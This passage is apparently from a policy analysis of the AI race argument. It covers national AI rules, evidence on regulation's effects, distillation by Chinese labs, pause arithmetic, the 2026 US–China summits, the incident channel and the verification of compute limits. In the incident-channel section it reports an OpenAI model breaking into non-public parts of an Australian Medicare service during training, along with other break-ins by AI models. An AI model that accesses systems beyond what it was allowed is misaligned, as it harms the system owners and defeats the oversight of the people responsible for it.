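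Japan imposes almost no requirements specific to AI. Under its 2025 act, companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and offer guidance. Privacy, copyright and consumer law still apply, as they do in the other three places. South Korea's rules fall somewhere between Japan's and the EU's. A company there would have to tell users about its use of AI, label the AI's output and, if it were foreign and large enough, appoint a local representative.

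Small changes to the product could alter the comparison. If the company gave the chatbot a personality and sold it as a virtual friend, China would require a further safety assessment and a separate mode for minors. If it sold the same model to European employers to sort job applications, the high-risk rules would apply from December 2027.

### Is the West more cautious?

The EU's AI laws are cautious and Japan's are permissive, but the United States and China, the pair that matters most in the race argument, do not fit the pattern of a cautious West and a permissive East. Of these four, only China requires companies to get official clearance before releasing an ordinary chatbot. American federal law is closer to Japan's than to the EU's. South Korea's law resembles a lighter version of the EU's, while Taiwan and Britain rely mainly on existing laws.

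Differences in enforcement give the stereotype some support. Western rules may be harder to evade, since independent courts enforce them and European fines are far larger than Chinese or Korean ones. Chinese officials can also relax a rule when it gets in the way of a national goal, and companies in the EU can't count on that. But the same discretion lets Chinese regulators shut down a product quickly, which may be worse than a fine for a small company. The EU has also relaxed its timetable under pressure from industry.

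American and Chinese laws also address different risks. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois concentrate on catastrophic accidents and misuse of frontier models. According to IAPP, Chinese rules have concentrated on content, algorithms and data, and expanded in 2026 to cover ethics, AI agents and AI companions. A Chinese company faces more checks than an American one on what its chatbot tells the public, but fewer legal duties to publish how it would prevent a catastrophe.

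The Chinese rules also allow a factory or bank to use generative AI internally without filing it with regulators, provided it doesn't offer the service to the public. China's strictest AI rules therefore apply mainly to consumer products and much less to the industrial uses its government most wants to spread.

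## Whether regulation slows AI

Premise 3 of the race argument is that caution slows the building or use of AI. A rule can do this by slowing frontier research, discouraging people from founding or funding new firms, delaying a product's arrival in a country, or reducing how many people use it. One effect can occur without the others. If Meta keeps a new model out of the EU, its researchers in California carry on as before, but European companies can't use it. Slower research matters most on the frontier account of strategic advantage, and lower use on the diffusion account.

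Much of the best evidence comes from privacy law, because most AI laws are too new to study. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

### Late launches in the EU

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research institute GovAI, covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, and it attributes nine to other causes, such as a shortage of compute or poor support for a language.

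The best models mostly reached the UK and EU without delay. The UK never waited for the top-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the top model, but European developers could build applications on it from the first day. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, more than any other developer studied. Delays have become rarer, and none affected a publicly released model in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the bigger obstacle for Europeans, because US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable.

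Most of the regulatory delays came from data-protection law, which affected models that handle images, sound or live video more than text-only models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but the act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period, when the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

How officials apply a law can matter as much as its text. In 2024 Meta kept the versions of its Llama model that handle images and sound out of the EU but planned to release them in Britain, which had similar data-protection rules, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Meta complained that EU regulation was unpredictable. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays than Britain because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how the rules applied to language models.

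Companies may not give their real reasons for a delay. Many European policymakers suspect them of slowing launches to make a political point, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, though the companies say they are only being prudent. GovAI relied on public sources, so it may have counted some delays as regulatory when regulation was only an excuse. Other delays had a clear official cause. For example, Google postponed its Bard chatbot in 2023 after Ireland's data-protection regulator raised concerns.

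Finished products seem to reach Europe later than the models inside them. Euronews (2025) reports that major technology products usually arrive three to five months after their American launch, and sometimes nearly a year after, though not always because of regulation. Meanwhile, Americans learn to use the products and build them into their work. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) connects a delay by Apple with the Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest platforms, one by OpenAI with the AI Act, and one by Meta with the GDPR. The AI Act's duties had not begun in 2024, so OpenAI's delay can only have been a precaution.

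### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ruled that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and Italians lost access to it until late April. The ban came suddenly, so economists could use it as a natural experiment, comparing the change in Italy with the change in similar countries over the same days. This method is called difference-in-differences. If Italian programmers' output fell by 2% while French programmers' output rose by 3%, the estimated effect of the ban would be a loss of five percentage points.

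*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examines the effect of Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Among Italian users who listed a company or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by about half for the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. But releases are rare, with about a 2.4% chance on any day, and broader measures of output showed no clear change.

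Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this result in their revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Using data on more than 36,000 programmers, they compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it and found no overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. In the first two days of the ban, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their changes. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers whose errors they couldn't spot. More experienced programmers resolved somewhat fewer reported problems.

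*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same ban. It followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced coding activity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%, and beginners lost the most productivity. When access returned, programmers reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more.

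The longer study is better evidence about lasting effects, because a programmer can put off a difficult task for four days but not for four weeks. Still, Bonabi and colleagues counted actions such as saving changes to code, and more actions don't always mean better software. These estimates probably understate the harm a complete ban on AI would do. Italians could still use GitHub's AI coding assistant, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sharp rise in searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location. A ban in 2026 would also take away agents that do whole programming tasks, which ChatGPT could not do in 2023.

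*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed firms. A month of lost work could hardly reduce a firm's value that much, so shareholders may have feared a longer ban or further restrictions.

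People also get round restrictions that last much longer. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries without legal access, such as China, than in countries with it. This shows that a legal ban can leave a good deal of use in place. It doesn't mean that the restrictions increased use, because scientists who aren't native English speakers have more reason to want help writing papers, and they might have used ChatGPT even more with legal access.

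### New firms and investment under the GDPR

Privacy law seems to have affected young firms more than programmers. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares European and American start-ups before and after May 2018, when enforcement began. In the first months of enforcement, European start-ups made 17.6% fewer deals with investors than expected from the American trend, and the average deal raised 39.6% less money.

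The published version of the study, which covers January 2014 to April 2019, found that monthly deals fell by 26.1%, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). Deals fell by 31% for firms that rely heavily on data, and early-stage deals fell by 34%. The fall was largest in the first six months but partly continued for the next six.

Comparing Europe with America could exaggerate Europe's loss if investors moved their money across the Atlantic. If each had 100 deals and ten moved from Europe to America, Europe would lose 10% of its deals but the measured effect would be 20 percentage points. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so such moves are probably not the main explanation. However, some American investors did pull back. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic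 Venture Investment?*, found that European industries that depend on data had a 19.2% relative fall in funding rounds with American investors but no European ones.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of existing apps disappeared because of the GDPR, and the number of new ones fell by half. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, though many of the missing apps may have been ones that hardly anyone wanted. The remaining apps collected less personal information, which was the law's purpose.

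The GDPR covers American apps with European users as well as European apps. The loss of apps therefore harmed consumers but did not necessarily put European developers at a disadvantage to American ones. The race argument applies only to rules that hold back one side's developers or users more than the other's.

Established firms adapted more easily. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues found in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* that EU firms stored 26% less data and processed 15% less than comparable American firms after the GDPR. They estimate that the law raised the cost of data by 22% but total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data was a small part of these firms' spending. The increase would be larger for an AI company. If data made up a tenth of its costs and it couldn't use less, a 22% rise would add 2.2% to the total.

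Rules that apply only above a certain firm size can also discourage firms from growing. In France, a firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* found that the share of firms producing innovations drops sharply just below 50 employees. Firms just below the threshold also innovated less than others when demand for their exports rose. The paper estimates that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

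The lost French innovations were minor, and the rules had no clear effect on radical inventions. A firm that will pay the cost of crossing the limit has a reason to try a big innovation. Privacy law may work differently. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026), a review for the Brussels think tank CERRE, cites evidence that the GDPR moved firms from radical innovation towards small improvements.

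AI laws also use thresholds. California's is based on a developer's revenue, and the EU's on training compute. Like the French firms, a developer just below a threshold might choose to stay there to avoid the extra duties. The largest laboratories are too far above the thresholds to gain anything by holding back.

There is little direct evidence on the AI Act. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, published by the International Monetary Fund, examined share prices around the European Commission's first proposal in April 2021. Firms that had a large EU presence and were rapidly hiring AI staff gained more than others, especially if their AI was high-risk. Investors apparently expected experience with EU rules to become an advantage, which could also mean they expected newcomers to struggle. The proposal came before ChatGPT and did not yet include the rules on general-purpose models.

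In a survey reported in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products, as did 44% of small American companies, which have no general federal AI law. If both groups judged their delays in the same way, most of the European delays would probably have happened without Europe's stricter rules. A third of the European developers had removed or weakened features to comply. Companies that dislike regulation may blame it too readily, so these figures are weaker evidence than the studies of investment.

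### Other reasons why Europe trails

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, attributes Europe's lack of large technology companies to four causes other than regulation. Europe's digital market is divided among many countries, so a firm that succeeds in one can't easily expand into the rest. Its capital markets provide less money for growing companies. Harsh bankruptcy laws discourage risk-taking, and Europe does less than the United States to attract skilled immigrants.

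The industry's history supports Bradford. Amazon, Google and Facebook were all dominant long before the GDPR. Europe had privacy rules from the 1990s, so regulation may have played some part, but those rules were much less strict than the ones critics now blame.

The size of the gap also supports this view. Together, the early estimates by Jia and colleagues imply that the GDPR roughly halved the money going to European start-ups. If it also halved investment in British AI companies, which received $4.5 billion in 2024, they would have received $9 billion without the law. American companies received $109 billion. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so American investment per person would still be more than twice as high.

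This is consistent with the measured effects of the GDPR, since a law can reduce the number of new firms by a quarter and still be a small part of why Europe has no equivalent of Google. Bradford concludes that the United States could have both ambitious regulation and a strong technology industry, provided it keeps its other advantages. That is plausible for moderate rules, but the comparison with Europe provides little evidence about the effects of much stricter rules than Europe's.

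### China's crackdown and its release approvals

China had its own regulatory shock between 2020 and 2022. In November 2020 regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. They fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in April 2021. That July they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, and the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Regulators approved no new video games for about eight months. Alibaba's shares fell by roughly four fifths between October 2020 and October 2022.

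Some of that loss had other causes, including pandemic lockdowns, a property slump and the threat that American exchanges would expel Chinese companies. A comparison group is also hard to find, because the crackdown reached most of China's large internet companies at about the same time.

China still produced strong AI developers soon after the crackdown. DeepSeek and Moonshot both started in 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen became one of the world's most popular families of open-weight models. Officials had mainly punished consumer internet businesses while continuing to support chips, AI and industrial software, which may have pushed engineers and money towards AI. DeepSeek also had funding from its founder's hedge fund, so it didn't depend on nervous outside investors. But the crackdown may have delayed China's work on large language models. Alibaba and Tencent were cutting jobs in 2022, just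 as OpenAI was preparing ChatGPT, and might otherwise have invested in these models sooner.

China's release approvals had a more visible effect at first. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 but couldn't open it to the general public until 31 August, five and a half months later. That wait was more than twice as long as the EU's for Claude 3 Opus. The approval process may not explain the whole delay, because Baidu used the time to improve a product that had disappointed early testers.

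The process now seems quicker for established developers. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in October, which would have been difficult if each new model had to wait half a year. Foreign products can wait much longer. Apple's AI features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones about five months later, but were still unavailable in mainland China at the end of 2025. Apple needed both a Chinese partner and official approval, and trade tensions may have added to the delay.

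### Rules, trust and use

The European Commission has long argued that regulation can speed up the adoption of technology by making people trust it. This could happen when buyers can't judge a product for themselves. A hospital may not know whether software for reading X-rays works as well as its seller claims, and may buy it only if an independent body has checked it. Common rules can also give firms a larger market. Meyers and de Streel, whose review had support or input from Amazon, Microsoft and several regulators, give the example of mobile phones. Europe required a single standard, GSM, and its manufacturers Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders in the 1990s.

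Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can encourage innovation, and economists have debated the idea since. According to Meyers and de Streel, there is reasonable evidence that such rules change the direction of innovation and prompt inventions that would not otherwise have happened. The claim that the rules make firms more productive overall is more controversial. European lawmakers hoped the GDPR would create a thriving industry in privacy technology, but it did not. Meyers and de Streel conclude that rules help when they fix a real market failure and firms have a workable alternative to what they were doing before.

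Regulation doesn't seem to be the main influence on how many people use AI. The share of people using generative AI is nearly three times as high in Ireland as in Romania, although the AI Act and GDPR apply in both. France, where the same laws apply, is also well ahead of the United States, so EU law evidently doesn't prevent wide use.

South Koreans use generative AI much more than the Japanese do, even though South Korea's AI law is binding and Japan's is permissive. A permissive law is therefore not enough to put a country ahead in AI use.

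Koreans already used AI more than the Japanese before Korea's law took effect in January 2026, so the contrast doesn't show that the law increased use. Companies that break the law also don't yet face fines. Japan's low use likewise began before its 2025 law. Better Korean-language models and more favourable public attitudes more likely explain the gap. A stronger test would check whether Korean firms slow their adoption once fines begin, compared with similar firms in Japan or Taiwan.

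### Research at frontier laboratories

None of these studies measured how regulation affects the speed of research at a frontier laboratory. They mostly followed start-ups, app makers, French manufacturers and programmers. If complying with a law costs every developer $10 million a year, it could ruin a start-up with $15 million in funding but would take 0.1% of the budget of a laboratory that spends $10 billion a year. The percentages for small firms probably overstate what similar rules would cost OpenAI or Anthropic.

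Delays are harder to compare. A laboratory waiting for permission to release a model loses revenue and customer feedback, but it can meanwhile use the model in its own research. A rule against training the model or using it internally would slow research much more directly. Privacy law has occasionally affected training. In June 2024, at the request of Ireland's data-protection regulator, Meta paused plans to train its models on Europeans' public posts, and it did not start that training until about a year later. Meta could still train on plenty of other data, so the pause may have made little difference to its models.

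Japan's permissive rules on training data have not been enough to produce a frontier laboratory. Chips and money seem more important. American export controls on China are the clearest case of law slowing frontier research. Domestic limits on chips, data centres or large training runs could have a similar effect, but the estimates from privacy law can't show how large it would be.

In the long run, a rule that has little effect on today's laboratories could still slow progress at the frontier by discouraging new firms. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2023. If AI rules reduced the number of new firms as much as the GDPR seems to have done, some of the firms never founded might have become leading laboratories.

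## Whether the other side would press ahead

Premise 4 of the race argument holds only if Chinese leaders would carry on while the United States slowed down, and if Chinese companies could maintain their pace with fewer new American models to learn from. Chinese statements and spending give some idea of what the leaders would choose. Whether the companies could maintain their pace depends on how much of their progress comes from American work.

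### What China's leaders and companies have said and done

Xi Jinping tells officials both to speed up AI development and to keep it under control. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called for self-reliance in chips and software, and for systems to monitor AI's risks and respond to emergencies. He backed AI development again at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, but also called for strong regulation and oversight, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026).

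China's government spending suggests that it wants to develop AI quickly. It set up a 344 billion yuan chip fund in 2024 and a 60 billion yuan AI fund in January 2025, together worth more than $50 billion. China also has reasons to distrust any freeze, since a freeze would keep it in second place. It has long refused to join American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons, arguing that the countries with far larger arsenals should cut theirs first. If the United States paused alone, China would have its best chance yet to overtake it. Gao Wen's remark in December that development is paramount is consistent with pressing ahead, although Gao advises the government and does not decide its policy.

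Other evidence suggests that China might accept some limits. Its main AI programme, AI Plus, sets targets for using AI, and companies could meet many of them with existing models. A cap on the largest training runs would therefore hinder the programme less than it would hinder an American laboratory trying to build superintelligence.

Chinese officials also worry about AI safety. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, lists loss of human control as a risk. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep severe risks below set thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so this is a weak check. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made domestic pledges to test their models for dangers and set up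 safety teams.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first treated the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview as American hype, or as a pretext for denying China access. They then began to fear that American firms would build powerful cyber tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed. That fear gives Beijing a reason to want rules on misuse and crisis communication, but also to build an equivalent model quickly. Lee expects China to do both.

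Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200 chip is better evidence than any speech, because it involved a sacrifice. Washington approved sales of the chip, and China's leading AI companies wanted it, but Beijing held up the purchases while officials argued over whether buying it would deepen dependence on American technology. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

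Beijing chose not to buy the chips, accepting slower progress over the next year in return for independence from American technology. It therefore does not put speed above everything else. But it did not make this choice out of caution about AI, and the choice makes a future American pause riskier, because an American slowdown will slow China less as China comes to depend less on American technology.

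On this evidence, China would probably not slow down just because the United States did. It might agree to rules about dangers that both countries face, as long as the rules did not also make the American lead permanent.

### Learning from the leader

A follower learns a lot just by seeing what works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of the reasoning and did not publish the training method, but rivals now knew that the approach was worth devoting chips to. About four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. DeepSeek published its method, so American developers could learn from it too.

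Distillation transfers more. The follower sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model to produce answers like the rest. In a test reported in its R1 paper, DeepSeek trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. One copy learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, and scored 47% on a hard mathematics competition. The other learned from about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared largely with R1, and scored 72.6%.

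The same paper says that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more trial-and-error training. Distillation is therefore a better way to catch up than to overtake. The experiment shows how powerful distillation is, but DeepSeek used its own model, R1, so the result is not evidence that anyone distilled American models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, as one would expect of a company trying to follow the frontier closely.

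Anthropic lobbies for tighter controls on China, and outsiders cannot check its records. The number of exchanges is also weak evidence of how much the Chinese models improved as a result. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, though it accepts that some were on web pages in its training data.

Theft is harder to measure. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he was working with Chinese companies. A pause in training would not stop this kind of theft, because laboratories would still have secrets to steal.

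### Would American rules slow China too?

In September 2026 some critics of Trump's policy argued that regulating AI in the United States could slow China too. The analysis described in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier it pulls, who slows down when the boat does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment attributes this dependence to distillation, which Chinese companies rely on because they have only an estimated tenth of the computing power that the United States has.

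Comparing China to a water skier towed by the United States exaggerates its dependence, because China has its own chips, data and researchers. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model at using a computer's command line, which the company could hardly have managed by imitation alone. The long-run gap of about seven months doesn't show that China relies on the leader's progress, since an independent follower advancing at the same speed would also stay a steady distance behind.

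The effect would also vary with the rule. If a law made American companies test each new model for a month before releasing it, Chinese companies would have to wait a month longer to distil it, while its American maker could use it for research during that month. Such a law might lengthen the American lead. A law that limited training would slow American companies directly and Chinese companies only in part. Better security would slow only the Chinese companies, while a duty to publish technical details could speed them up.

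### An illustrative sum

Suppose the United States leads by L months and pauses for P months. If Chinese progress is independent of American work, the pause shortens the lead by P months. If a share d of Chinese progress depends on new American work, China advances during the pause at 1 − d times its usual speed, and the lead shrinks by P(1 − d) months. The United States stays ahead as long as P is less than L/(1 − d).

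The table uses a lead of seven months. The values of d are invented, since nobody has measured it.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on the United States (d) | Lead left after a 6-month pause | Lead left after a 12-month pause | Pause that uses up the whole lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 month | None; China 5 months ahead | 7 months |
| 0.25 | 2.5 months | None; China 2 months ahead | 9.3 months |
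| 0.5 | 4 months | 1 month | 14 months |
| 0.75 | 5.5 months | 4 months | 28 months |

A six-month pause preserves some lead in every row, but a year's pause does so only if d is above about 0.42. The starting lead matters just as much. If it is eight months, a year's pause preserves some of it when d is above a third, but if it is three months, d must be above three quarters.

The calculation treats d as constant, but it probably changes as Chinese companies catch up. When the pause begins, they are months behind and can still distil American models already on sale, and they run out of models to copy only as they draw level. If China kept its full speed until it was two months behind and then advanced at half speed, it would close a seven-month gap in nine months, not the 14 in the table. China's dependence on American models therefore protects the United States better against being overtaken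 than against losing most of its lead.

The calculation also assumes that every leading American developer pauses, and that the pause covers research as well as large training runs. It leaves out China's response, which might be to spend more, hire American researchers or slow down as well. Both countries would keep building data centres during a pause, and the United States, which has more chips on order, might advance faster after the pause than before it. Finally, the calculation treats every month as equal, although a month's lag matters more as progress speeds up.

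### Delays and limits from the companies

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

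Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. One would expect a small effect when one company delays one stage of its work while its American competitors carry on. For the same reason, the delay reduces the United States' lead over China very little. The pause in releases might even increase that lead slightly by keeping Anthropic's newest models away from anyone who wants to distil them.

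On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards, and the limits would rise over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

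Agreed limits need a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Any laboratory can calculate it on an agreed set of documents without revealing how its model works, which would be useful if the laboratories are rivals.

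Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that DeepSeek used. That training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous. This loophole would weaken any agreement with China that used the same measure.

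### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they set up boards to handle trade and investment disputes and left an AI safety protocol under discussion. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, argued in DigiChina that Mythos had strengthened the case for crisis channels and joint defence. He also argued that Washington should consider letting China use such models to protect Chinese infrastructure.

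By September the two governments had more to discuss, because American companies had disclosed a series of break-ins by their own models. On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that the proposal did not cover chip export controls. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. American and Chinese officials had met about AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden.

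The presidents' public positions on AI controls differed. Before the summit, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi called at the summit for safeguards to keep AI under human control, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. At the UN Security Council the day before, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, had asked for a global framework based on consensus. Trump had told the UN that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

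Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a communication channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Xinhua's Japanese service reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said two days after the announcement that Beijing was willing to continue the dialogue, but that the UN should be central to governing AI.

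In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi again urged the United States and China to work together on AI's security risks, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

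Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced its new limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including rented ones, but China kept talking. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the chip limits and an unfinished tariff deal would test the improvement in relations. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

In Washington and Shenzhen, Xi asked for AI safeguards while Trump resisted new restrictions. China risks little by asking because it is behind, and a UN process would give it more influence over American companies than it has now. But these exchanges are hard to reconcile with the claim that only Beijing's refusal prevents a joint slowdown. Nobody has tested that claim, because the American government has not offered a joint slowdown.

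### What the incident channel requires

The published commitment is very short. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the countries agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is just as brief. Neither text obliges anyone to slow down, test a model or let the other country inspect anything.

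Bessent described a more ambitious arrangement in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not mention that work. Public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either government should do after an alert.

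The usual model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, created under a 1987 American-Soviet agreement. The American and Russian centres exchange messages in fixed formats around the clock, mostly to notify each other of actions covered by arms control treaties. Al-Sayed (2026) notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that a government knows when it is about to test its own missile, but private companies run the most advanced AI, and officials learned of some of this year's break-ins only because the companies reported them.

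One of those incidents shows the difficulty. During an internal training exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. If the service had been Chinese, OpenAI would have had to notice the intrusion and tell the American government, which would have had to judge it serious enough for an alert. Chinese officials would then have had to believe it was an accident.

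California's 15-day deadline for incident reports would be far too slow for the worst cases. American and Chinese security experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the governments might have only minutes to decide whether they were under attack, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. The new dialogue could help build that habit. The dialogue is some evidence that China will cooperate against accidents, but very little that it would limit its own models.

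### How each side could check on the other

A real slowdown would need verification, because each government would suspect the other of training in secret. Chips are the easiest thing to check because they are physical objects and only a few companies make the advanced ones. Inspectors could compare those companies' sales records with the chips they found in declared data centres. China's own output and smuggled chips would be harder to count.

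Large training runs also use a lot of power. For example, a run of 10²⁷ operations over three months would need roughly 320,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working at 40% of their top speed. With cooling and networking, they would draw around 450 megawatts, nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellite images can show a site of that size and its power lines, but not whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

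In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way for inspectors to check how a developer had trained its models. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would later give inspectors a record of its training, and they would rerun small parts of it to check that the results matched the fingerprints. If a fingerprint matched no declared model, the developer would have to explain it. The method could keep a model's parameters secret, but it requires trusted hardware in every large data centre, and each government would worry that the other had tampered with it.

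Inspectors would find it almost impossible to detect better algorithms, and distillation needs far fewer chips than training a frontier model from scratch. Some developers would therefore evade a limit on training runs, and the amount of computing it allowed would have to fall as methods improved. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could delay even those.

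Checks can be imperfect if they are quick enough. If the United States had a seven-month lead and inspectors took four months to discover that China had resumed training, the United States would still be about three months ahead. China has no lead to protect it from such a delay, so an American breach that went unnoticed for four months would leave it further behind than when it signed. Beijing therefore has more reason than Washington to insist on fast and intrusive inspections, and it would have to accept the same inspections in its own data centres.

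## Whether a lag becomes a military disadvantage

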